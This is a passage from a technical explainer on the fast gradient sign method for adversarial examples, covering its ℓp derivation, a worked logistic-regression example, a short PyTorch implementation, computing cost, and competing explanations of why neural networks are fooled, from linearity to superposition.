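where ‖g‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of the |g_i|^q. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. It gives the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has an ℓp norm of at most 1. The norm ℓ∞ is dual to ℓ1, ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the linearised problem for every p at once:

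δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · ( |g_i| / ‖g‖_q )^(1/(p−1))

As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0, the bracket becomes 1 and only the sign remains, which gives FGSM. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step follows the gradient itself. As p approaches 1, the exponent goes to infinity and every entry except the largest goes to 0.

| Budget | Best step for the linearised loss | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
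| ℓ∞ | ε sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | ε g / ‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ε sign(g_k) on the largest entry k, 0 elsewhere | ε‖g‖∞ |

The attacker gains |g_i| for each unit of the ℓ1 budget used on entry i, so the whole budget should go where |g_i| is largest. Lyu and colleagues' formula for this case omits the absolute value and the sign, so read literally, it would choose the largest positive derivative even if a negative one were larger in size. If several entries tie for the largest |g_i|, the attacker may divide the budget among them in any proportion, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out. The attack library behind SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.gradient_processing* divides it equally.

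Only the ℓ∞ version reduces the gradient to its signs, so the name "fast gradient sign method" doesn't fit the others. CleverHans' *attacks module* uses the name "Fast Gradient Method" (FGM) for the whole family. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) applies the ℓ2 version to neural networks that correct errors in received radio signals. The ℓ2 norm suits that problem because its square measures the energy of the interference.

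### A logistic regression by hand

Logistic regression is a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. It computes a score s = w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b, and it predicts +1 if s is positive. The probability of +1 is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the cross-entropy loss is

J(x, y) = ln(1 + e^(−ys))

By the chain rule, the input gradient is

g = −y · σ(−ys) · w

The factor σ(−ys) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

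Take w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3), b = 0, the input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2) and the correct label y = +1. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.45, so the model is right, with a probability of 0.61 and a loss of 0.493. The wrong label has a probability of 0.389, and multiplying each weight by −0.389 gives

g = (−0.779, 0.389, −0.195, 1.168)

With ε = 0.1, the FGSM perturbation takes only the signs:

δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1)

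The changed input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The four changes lower the score by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3, or 0.65 in total. The score falls from 0.45 to −0.20, so the model now predicts −1. The loss rises to 0.798.

The ℓ1 norm of g is 2.531, so the linear approximation gives a loss of 0.493 + 0.253 = 0.746, which is 0.052 too low. The estimate is low because the logistic loss is convex in the input, and a convex function never falls below its tangent. With ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.013, about a quarter as much, as expected from the ε² rule.

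No perturbation within the budget lowers the score more than the FGSM perturbation does. The score is linear, so its lowest value over the allowed set lies at a corner, where every entry of δ is 0.1 or −0.1. With four input values there are 16 corners, and only two of them bring the score below zero. One is the FGSM perturbation. The other differs from it only in the third entry, which has the smallest weight, and gives a score of −0.10.

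Chan's lecture also gives the smallest ℓ∞ budget that moves an input to the boundary of a linear classifier, which is the absolute value of the score divided by ‖w‖₁. Here that is 0.45/6.5, or about 0.069. Any larger budget can change the label.

The FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.4. The table compares it with the best step of ℓ2 norm 0.2 and the best step of ℓ1 norm 0.4.

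| Step | δ | Largest change | New score | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.798 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.2 | (−0.106, 0.053, −0.026, 0.159) | 0.159 | −0.305 | 0.857 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.4 | (0, 0, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.75 | 1.137 |

For the same Euclidean length, the ℓ2 step lowers the score more than FGSM because it concentrates on the entries with large weights. But it moves the fourth entry by 0.159, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The ℓ1 step moves that entry even further, from 0.2 to 0.6. Each step lowers the score as much as its own budget allows, so none of the three is the strongest in general. FGSM looks weak by ℓ2 length only because a quarter of its squared length comes from changing an entry that barely affects the score.

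### Where the step is exact

In the example, FGSM found the true worst case although its prediction of the loss was off. This holds for every logistic regression and every budget. After a perturbation, the quantity ys becomes

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = ys + y w·δ

and the loss ln(1 + e^(−ys)) rises whenever ys falls. The attacker therefore wants y w·δ to be as low as possible. By Hölder's inequality it cannot fall below −ε‖w‖₁, and it reaches that value at δ = −εy sign(w). FGSM makes the same choice. The gradient is −yσ(−ys)w, and since σ(−ys) is always positive, its sign is −y sign(w). The gradient's length changes from place to place, but its signs do not. FGSM therefore solves the 2025 paper's equation too, because the gradients at x and at x + δ have the same signs.

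When Goodfellow and colleagues introduce the linear case, they write the perturbation as η = sign(w) and leave out ε. Taken at face value, this would change every pixel by 1, the full distance from black to white. They go on to say that the score grows by εmn for n weights of average size m, which is right only for η = ε sign(w). In the worked example, m is 1.625 and n is 4, so εmn is the 0.65 by which the score moved. (The growth with n is the basis of their explanation of why adversarial examples exist.)

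Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary MNIST digits and 99 per cent on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. Because the signs of the gradient depend only on the weights w and the label y, every 3 received the same perturbation and every 7 received its negative. They print this pattern and remark that a person would not readily see how it relates to 3s and 7s.

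For most models, an error rate under attack is only a lower bound on the adversarial risk. Here it equals the adversarial risk in the corrupted-instance sense, as long as the attacker may move pixels outside the range from 0 to 1. The model still classifies an attacked image correctly only if the image's ys is greater than ε‖w‖₁, and about one image in a hundred met that condition in the test.

Exactness does not extend to linear classifiers with three or more classes. Consider a single input value x and three classes with the scores

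z_A = 0, z_B = x − 1, z_C = −4x − 3

At x = 0 the scores for A, B and C are 0, −1 and −3, and the correct label is A. The derivative of the loss is p_B − 4p_C, or 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12, so FGSM raises x. With ε = 0.9, x becomes 0.9 and the scores become 0, −0.1 and −6.6, so the label is still A. Lowering x to −0.9 would have changed the scores to 0, −1.9 and 0.6, and the label to C. FGSM moved x towards B because B was the more likely mistake at x = 0, even though a change of at most 0.9 could only have changed the label to C.

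A linear model with many classes still has an exact solution, but finding it involves trying one perturbation for each wrong class. For a wrong class t, the lead z_t − z_y is a linear function of the input, so adding ε times the sign of its gradient makes the lead as large as the budget allows. If none of these perturbations changes the label, no perturbation within the budget does.

### Aiming at a chosen label

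In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wrong label t that they want, and lowers it:

δ = −ε sign(∇J(x, t))

In the targeted case, the derivation is the same as before, except that each entry takes the sign that makes its term as negative as possible. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.gradient_method* implements this by flipping the sign of the gradient and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

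With two classes, raising the loss for the correct label also lowers it for the wrong one, so the targeted and untargeted steps are the same. With more classes, they can point in opposite directions. In the three-class example, the derivative of the loss for target C is 4.12, so the targeted step lowers x to −0.9, and the model classifies it as C. The untargeted step failed with the same perturbation budget. An attacker who would accept any wrong label may therefore do better by running the targeted version once for each wrong class, which requires one backward pass per class.

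### The worst-case loss and the ℓ1 penalty

Because the worst perturbation of a logistic regression is known exactly, so is the worst-case loss. Replacing ys by ys − ε‖w‖₁ gives

max J = ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − ys))

Anyone who minimises the average of this expression over the training data is doing adversarial training without having to generate any adversarial examples. With ζ(z) for ln(1 + e^z), the formula is ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − ys). The 2014 paper prints it as

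ζ( y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b) )

The two formulas agree for y = +1, but for y = −1 the printed one subtracts ε‖w‖₁ where it should add it. If the correct label in the worked example were −1, the ordinary loss would be 0.943 and the worst-case loss 1.387, but the printed formula would give 0.598, which is lower than the ordinary loss. The error probably comes from the sentence before the printed formula, which gives the sign of the gradient as −sign(w). This is also correct only for y = +1.

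Because of this error, training with the formula as printed would make the weights no more robust than ordinary training does. The printed formula equals ζ(−y(w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁)), which is the ordinary logistic loss with b − ε‖w‖₁ in place of b. Since b is learned, training would find the same weights as before and a constant larger by ε‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the worst-case loss with ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, outside the function ζ. In the worst-case loss, ‖w‖₁ appears inside ζ. The table shows the effect of this difference for the weights in the worked example, with y = +1 and ε = λ = 0.1.

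| Score s | −5 | 0.45 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 5.007 | 0.493 | 0.007 |
| Added by the worst perturbation | 0.647 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Linear estimate, ε‖g‖₁ | 0.646 | 0.253 | 0.004 |
| Added by ℓ1 weight decay | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

When λ = ε, the worst perturbation and weight decay add almost the same amount to the loss for an input that the model gets badly wrong. For an input that the model gets right with confidence, the worst perturbation adds almost nothing, while weight decay adds as much as before. The slope of ζ is always below 1, so the worst perturbation always adds less than ε‖w‖₁, the amount that weight decay adds. Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training stops penalising the weights once the model has a large enough margin, but that a model too simple to reach that margin will fit the data worse.

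They argue that weight decay is even more pessimistic with several classes, because it assumes the attacker can disturb each class's score separately, whereas a single perturbation can rarely line up with the weights of every class at once. Their experiments with maxout networks, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, are consistent with this. Adversarial training on MNIST worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the error on the training set stayed above 5 per cent. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit. The two values are not directly comparable, however, because the first layer's weights are only one part of the input gradient in a deep network.

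For a general network, the counterpart of ‖w‖₁ is the norm of the gradient. Lyu and colleagues substitute the best linearised step back into the loss and obtain

J(x, y) + ε‖g‖_q

as an approximate training objective for an ℓp budget. Unlike weight decay, this penalty depends on the input and shrinks when the model is confident, as the third row of the table shows. They were uneasy about the version that corresponds to FGSM, because the ℓ1 norm of the gradient doesn't treat all directions alike, and they ran most of their experiments with p = 2.

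### Zero gradients and the pixel range

The derivation left out the case g_i = 0. In that case g_iδ_i is zero for any δ_i, so every value from −ε to ε is equally good for the linearised problem. The usual convention, sign(0) = 0, leaves the input value unchanged. Lyu and colleagues use it, as does *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020). In the toy classifier from the first section, neither score depends on x₃, so FGSM leaves x₃ unchanged.

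The derivative can also be zero where a harmful perturbation exists. The hinge loss used by support vector machines, max(0, 1 − ys), is flat at 0 whenever ys is above 1. The gradient there is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged, although the perturbation −εy sign(w) would lower ys by as much as it would for any other input. The result for two-class linear models therefore needs a loss whose derivative is never zero, such as cross-entropy.

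Software can also introduce such zeros. Captum, a library for interpreting neural networks, has an FGSM function that by default treats any derivative below 10⁻⁶ as zero. If the model in the worked example had a score of 15, σ(−15) would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the largest entry of g about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The threshold would set every entry to zero and the attack would do nothing, even though in exact arithmetic the signs are the same at a score of 15 as at 0.45. Lei and colleagues had a related problem, because the decoders they attacked contain hard decisions that make gradients unstable. They averaged the gradient over copies of the signal with random noise added, and took the ℓ2 step along the average.

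The derivation also omits the pixel range. An image file cannot store a value below 0 or above 1, so x + ε sign(g) may not be a valid image. The usual remedy is to clip, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For an ℓ∞ budget, the clipped result is still optimal for the linearised problem. With both limits, the problem still splits by coordinate, and x'_i must lie between the larger of x_i − ε and 0 and the smaller of x_i + ε and 1. The best choice is the upper end of this interval if g_i is positive and the lower end if it is negative, which is the value that clipping the FGSM result gives. Chan obtains the same formula, and the argument shows that clipped FGSM remains exact for logistic regression. When clipping changes the image, the predicted gain falls below ε‖g‖₁ because some entries change by less than ε.

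Clipping an ℓ2 step, on the other hand, leaves part of the budget unused. Take two pixels x = (0.9, 0.5) with g = (4, 3) and a budget of ε = 0.5. The ℓ2 step is (0.4, 0.3), which would take the first pixel to 1.3, above the maximum of 1. Clipping reduces the perturbation to (0.1, 0.3), which has a length of 0.32 and a predicted gain of 1.3. The attacker could have used the rest of the budget to change the second pixel more. The perturbation (0.1, 0.49) has a length of 0.5, keeps both pixels in range and has a predicted gain of 1.87.

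We can find the best legal ℓ2 step by scaling g and clipping the result, increasing the scale until the clipped step has length ε or no pixel with a nonzero derivative has room left. CleverHans has a simpler option that ignores the gradient at any pixel already at the edge of the range if the step would push it over. If the first pixel were at 1.0, this option would put the whole budget on the second. At 0.9 the option has no effect, because the pixel still has a little room. The same problem arises for an ℓ1 budget, where the pixel with the largest derivative may have no room and the budget should go to the pixel with the next largest.

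### Code and computing cost

In Python, with the PyTorch library, the method takes a few lines:

```python
def fgsm(model, x, y, eps):
    x = x.clone().detach().requires_grad_(True)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="sum")
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
    return (x + eps * g.sign()).clamp(0, 1).detach()
```

The first line of the function copies the images and makes PyTorch track derivatives with respect to the copy. The second runs the model and computes the loss, the third computes g, and the last takes the step and clips the result. eps is on the same scale as x, so any rescaling of the pixels should happen inside the model. The model should also be in evaluation mode, since some layers behave randomly, or mix information between images, during training. For a targeted attack, y holds the chosen labels and the plus sign in the last line becomes a minus.

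The choice of y matters when the model already misclassifies an image. If y is the true label, the step moves the image further from the correct class. If the user supplies no labels, CleverHans uses the model's predictions as y, so the step moves the image away from the wrong label and may correct the mistake.

FGSM requires one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the forward pass uses each matrix entry once, and the backward pass to the input uses each entry once more when it multiplies by the transposed matrix. An FGSM example therefore takes about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary prediction, however many input values there are. By comparison, the finite-difference method needed 6,144 queries for the gradient of one CIFAR-10 image. An attack with 40 gradient steps takes about 40 times as much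 computation as FGSM.

In training, the backward pass also computes derivatives for the parameters, which roughly doubles its arithmetic. A normal training step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Creating an FGSM example first adds the equivalent of two more, or three if the program needlessly computes the parameter derivatives as well. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' estimate that a naive implementation roughly doubles training time.

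For very large models, even one backward pass per example can be a bottleneck. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced this pass with a linear regression that predicts the input gradient from the values in one of the network's hidden layers. They then took the sign of the prediction. Their program can stop the forward pass at that layer, so it skips the rest of the forward pass as well as the backward pass. On one language model, the method found about six times as many successful perturbations per second as FGSM, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by almost half. The results were less favourable on a second set of tests. Training the regression also requires exact gradients, and a new model or objective may require a new regression. The method is useful for someone who needs many adversarial examples and can discard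 the failures. For measuring robust accuracy, the exact gradient is safer because it usually misses fewer adversarial examples.

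## Does the linearity of neural networks explain why they are fooled?

FGSM treats the loss as if it were linear near the input. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and claimed that neural networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had instead suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets that only an extremely nonlinear function could have. These pockets would be spread through the input space like the rational numbers among the reals, so a random image would almost never fall into one but would always have one close by.

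### Many small changes add up

The 2014 argument starts from the fact that FGSM moves a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the n contributions cancel. The score then typically moves by εm√n if all the weights have the same size, and by somewhat more if they vary. FGSM's signs are therefore about √n times as effective as random ones, or 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image with 150,528 values.

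Suppose the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and the attacker changes each of the 150,528 values by one grey level, or 1/255. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the score rises by 5.9, enough to take a logistic regression from 95 per cent confidence in one class to 95 per cent confidence in the other. Changes with random signs would move the score by only about 0.015. The ℓ∞ budget does not shrink as images get larger, so every extra pixel lets the attacker move the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to the pattern that matches its weights even if other patterns in the image are much stronger.

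Goodfellow and colleagues then extended the argument to neural networks. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return the larger of 0 and their input. These networks are made up of linear pieces, as are maxout networks. Sigmoid units are curved, but designers tune them to stay near the middle of their range, where the curve is almost straight. These choices make networks easier to train, but the researchers thought they also make networks easier to fool.

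### The 2014 experiments

If networks are nearly linear, a single step based on a linear approximation should fool them. The table shows how several models did on FGSM examples.

| Model | Data | ε | Error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
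| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The ensemble was a test of whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging should remove. Averaging did not help much, as the ensemble's error was 87.9 per cent even when the attack used the gradient of only one of its twelve members. The generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, did no better.

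A radial-basis network responds strongly only near certain stored points, so its score does not keep growing as an input moves away from them. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one, it misclassified more than half of the digits, but its confidence in those wrong answers averaged 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on ordinary digits. This fits the linear account, although radial-basis networks differ from maxout networks in other ways. They generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper and more flexible versions, every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training set.

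Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked a maxout network's ten class scores as they increased ε for one image of a 4. Plotted against ε, the scores formed nearly straight segments, and the network kept giving wrong labels over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in pockets, as suggested in 2013, wrong labels would have appeared only at scattered values. The plot is hard to reconcile with that suggestion, although it covers only one image and one direction.

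For their last piece of evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a softmax regression on FGSM examples that had fooled a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same label 84.6 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer.

When both networks were wrong, the radial-basis network agreed with the maxout network 54.3 per cent of the time, well below 84.6 per cent but far above the 11 per cent expected from random choice among nine wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this agreement to a linear component in the radial-basis network's behaviour. An equally possible explanation is that some digits are hard for any classifier to tell apart, in which case part of the 84.6 per cent has nothing to do with linearity.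 They accept that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

### Ordinary scores grow too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the dimension argument accounts only for the change in the score. The attacker also has to overcome the original score, which may grow with n too.

In the example with 150,528 values and an average weight of 0.01, suppose that the input values have a typical size of 0.5 and can be positive or negative. If the weights are unrelated to the image, most of the contributions to the score cancel, leaving a score of about 1.9. An attack that changes the score by 5.9 easily reverses it. But if the weights match the image, the contributions add up and the score can be as high as 753, which is too large for the same attack to reverse. The effect of dimension therefore depends on how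 well the weights match the differences between the classes.

Tanay and Griffin tested whether having more inputs makes a linear classifier easier to fool, using MNIST 3s and 7s. They enlarged the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 by interpolation, added a little noise to both sets, and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Making them misclassify 99 per cent of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so multiplying the number of inputs by 51 gave the attacker almost no advantage.

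They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift all 5,000 pixels in the right half by 0.5, which turns that half grey. A person would then find the image ambiguous too. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity in high dimensions is not enough to produce adversarial examples.

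Tanay and Griffin also don't accept that the logistic regression on 3s and 7s is a good model of what happens in a deep network. Its perturbation at ε = 0.25 is easy to see, and they think it looks like an average 3 minus an average 7. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon was invisible in the image and looked like noise when viewed alone.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between two classes can lie very close to the data without causing errors on ordinary inputs. Suppose x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while x₂ is always very close to 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ and one that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ give the same labels on natural data. The first classifier's boundary is a distance of 1 from the data, but the second's is only about 0.1 away, because a small change to x₂ has a large effect. Tanay and Griffin call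 this "boundary tilting". In their experiments with support vector machines, it was strongest when they used little regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the classifier overfitted its training data.

A tilted boundary can be completely flat, and a single gradient step will cross it. The boundary-tilting criticism therefore shows that the linear account is incomplete, not that it is wrong about how attacks work. The account does not explain why training would produce weights that respond strongly to patterns that hardly vary in natural images.

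### How vulnerability grows with image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, correct the dimension argument in another way. The formula εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight m stays the same. Before training, however, the weights of a network are random numbers, and designers make them smaller when a unit has more inputs so that its output keeps roughly the same size. The usual choice is a variance of 1/n, which makes m proportional to 1/√n. The attack then moves the output by an amount proportional to

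ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n

while the output itself does not grow. Going from a 32 × 32 colour image to a 224 × 224 one multiplies n by 49, so vulnerability should increase sevenfold rather than 49-fold.

For a single unit, this is simple arithmetic. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that it also holds at initialisation for almost all common feedforward networks, including convolutional ones, however the layers are arranged. Their proof concerns ‖g‖₁, which determines FGSM's predicted gain. In their experiments, the dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary training and training on multi-step attacks, but weakened and eventually disappeared with stronger regularisation.

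This last finding may explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no effect of image size. A well-regularised linear classifier trained on enlarged digits has smooth weights that match the digits, so its scores grow with image size as fast as the attack's effect does. A network that keeps much of its initial randomness has weights whose contributions mostly cancel on a natural image but add up under attack.

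*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested the effect on trained networks by shrinking high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which kept the content the same. Across several architectures, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as the resolution rose. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but the paper leaves open whether the architecture or the geometry of the data is responsible.

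The geometric explanation does not involve linearity at all. It rests on the same fact as Diochnos and colleagues' bound for random bit strings: in a high-dimensional space, almost every point is close to the edge of any region that fills less than half of the space. The paper quotes a theorem by Shafahi and others for inputs in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then a random input from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

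1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density relative to a uniform distribution. For a uniform class, U = 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3 per cent for any classifier.

Photographs are far from uniformly distributed. If a class of 32 × 32 colour images occupied only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, U would be at least 2^3,072. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, or 15 times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* found that real image classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so the theorem's guarantee weakens as attacks get easier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue from similar facts that the classifiers are at fault rather than the images, since higher-resolution images should be easier to classify.

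### Proofs for random networks

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) also points out that the geometric explanation may show why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a method as simple as FGSM finds them. Near-linearity would explain FGSM's success, and several theorems show that networks with random weights are nearly linear in the relevant sense.

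The idea is easiest to see for a linear function f(x) = w·x with a random w of length 1 and an input of length √d. The two vectors are almost perpendicular, so f(x) is typically about 1 or −1, although it could be as large as √d. A step of length 1 or so along the gradient therefore changes the sign of f. That step is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 0.26 per cent for an input with 150,528 values.

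Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved the same for networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x)

with k hidden units, random weight vectors w_j, random signs a_j and an activation function ψ. They show that three things hold with high probability. The output is of constant size, the gradient is of constant length, and the gradient barely changes over distances much smaller than √d. A single step of constant length is then enough to flip the sign of the output. The step follows the gradient itself, as in the ℓ2 version of the method, and not its signs.

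For smooth activation functions, the result covers almost any width k up to nearly exponential in d. For ReLUs, the width must be at least of order d log² d, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps and it takes many units to average out the jumps. Earlier work by Daniely and Schacham used several gradient steps and covered ReLU networks much narrower than d, so a small gap remains around k = d. Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. They add that for ReLUs, one fixed direction, the sum of the vectors a_j w_j, fools the network on every input, much as a single pattern fooled the logistic regression on all the 3s.

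*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers. The relative size of the perturbation is still of order 1/√d, but the constants get much worse with depth. The paper also proves that the result fails for extremely deep random networks, which compute an almost constant function and so have no adversarial examples. The 2022 paper proves a one-step result for networks with other activation functions.

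These theorems support the linear account, but only for untrained random networks. Such networks have no true labels, so the theorems use the prediction-change definition. Training could make the weights match the data, as in the black-and-white images, or make the function less linear. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a hint, as input gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from its training data, a network may go back to behaving much as it did at initialisation.

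### How linear are trained networks?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured this linearity directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions, and its slope changes at the borders between them. Their algorithm finds every border along a straight line between two inputs, and they applied it to lines from an image to an FGSM example that fooled the network.

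The line between an image and its adversarial example crossed many of the network's linear regions, whereas both would be in the same region if the network were strictly linear. It also crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio of crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account.

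That claim is too strong, because the linear account doesn't need the two images to share a region. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves described the scores as piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line between the two images. These differed by more than 250 per cent on average, so the tangent at the original image described the network poorly further along the line.

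Even this result is less decisive than it sounds, because an FGSM example depends on the slope in one direction, while the 250 per cent refers to the whole gradient. In a high-dimensional space, most of the change in the gradient can be at right angles to the step. If the changes were in random directions, a 250 per cent difference spread over 3,072 inputs would typically alter the slope along the FGSM step by only about 6 per cent. Real changes are probably not random, so the true effect may be much larger. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms predicted vulnerability well in their experiments, which would be surprising if the linear approximation failed badly along the step. The measurements therefore rule out strict linearity, but the networks could still be linear enough for FGSM to work.

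Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This finding is harder to reconcile with the linear account, because if being "too linear" were the fault, robust training should have made the networks more curved. A likely reason is that a function can be linear and almost flat. A steep slope in directions that should not matter makes a network vulnerable, and near-linearity makes this slope easy to find and follow.

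### Fragile features

Training may produce steep slopes in such directions because they help the network predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and others argue that ordinary images contain patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using these patterns, even if people cannot see them.

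*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes the experiment behind this claim. Ilyas and others perturbed images so that a network would give them a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. A person looking at the training set might see dogs labelled "cat", yet the new network labelled clean images correctly. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats, because nothing else in the training set could have taught the network what a real cat looks like.

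This explanation places the cause in the data rather than the network, but it doesn't contradict the linear account. Liu's model that averages many features is very accurate, but it fails when an attacker shifts them all towards the opposite class, because the small effects add up as in the εmn argument. On this view, linearity explains how small changes combine, and the data explain why the network has weights on those inputs. The linear account alone would not have predicted that a network could learn to recognise real objects from perturbations.

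### Superposition

A more recent explanation is based on superposition, which means that a layer stores more features than it has units. Researchers who study how networks represent information often assume that each feature, such as "has fur" or "is striped", corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some of the directions have to overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This unwanted activation is called interference, and it does little harm as long as few features are active at once, as is normal for natural inputs.

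An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, some positively and some negatively. Changing each of the 50 by 0.1 with random signs changes the reading of the target feature by about 0.07. If the attacker chooses the signs so that all the effects add up, the reading changes by 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the 2014 argument about linearity, with features in place of pixels.

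*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first connected superposition to adversarial vulnerability. In small artificial networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The paper drew no firm conclusion about how much of the problem superposition causes in real networks.

Gorton and Lewis claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and are trained to reconstruct them. The networks store more features when each is rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features were active. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Conversely, training the toy networks on attacked inputs made them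 store fewer features per dimension.

The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody knows how to set the level of superposition in an ordinary image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare normal and robust versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust versions' activations better, which suggests less superposition. But this shows at most that robust training reduces superposition, not that superposition made the original network vulnerable.

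Gorton and Lewis also counted the features active in ResNet18's last stage. The average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 after a multi-step attack, as one would expect if attacks work through many interfering features. For FGSM examples it was only 128. They take this to mean that repeated steps exploit interference better than a single step does. The count also gives little support to superposition as an explanation of one-step attacks, unless most of those attacks failed.

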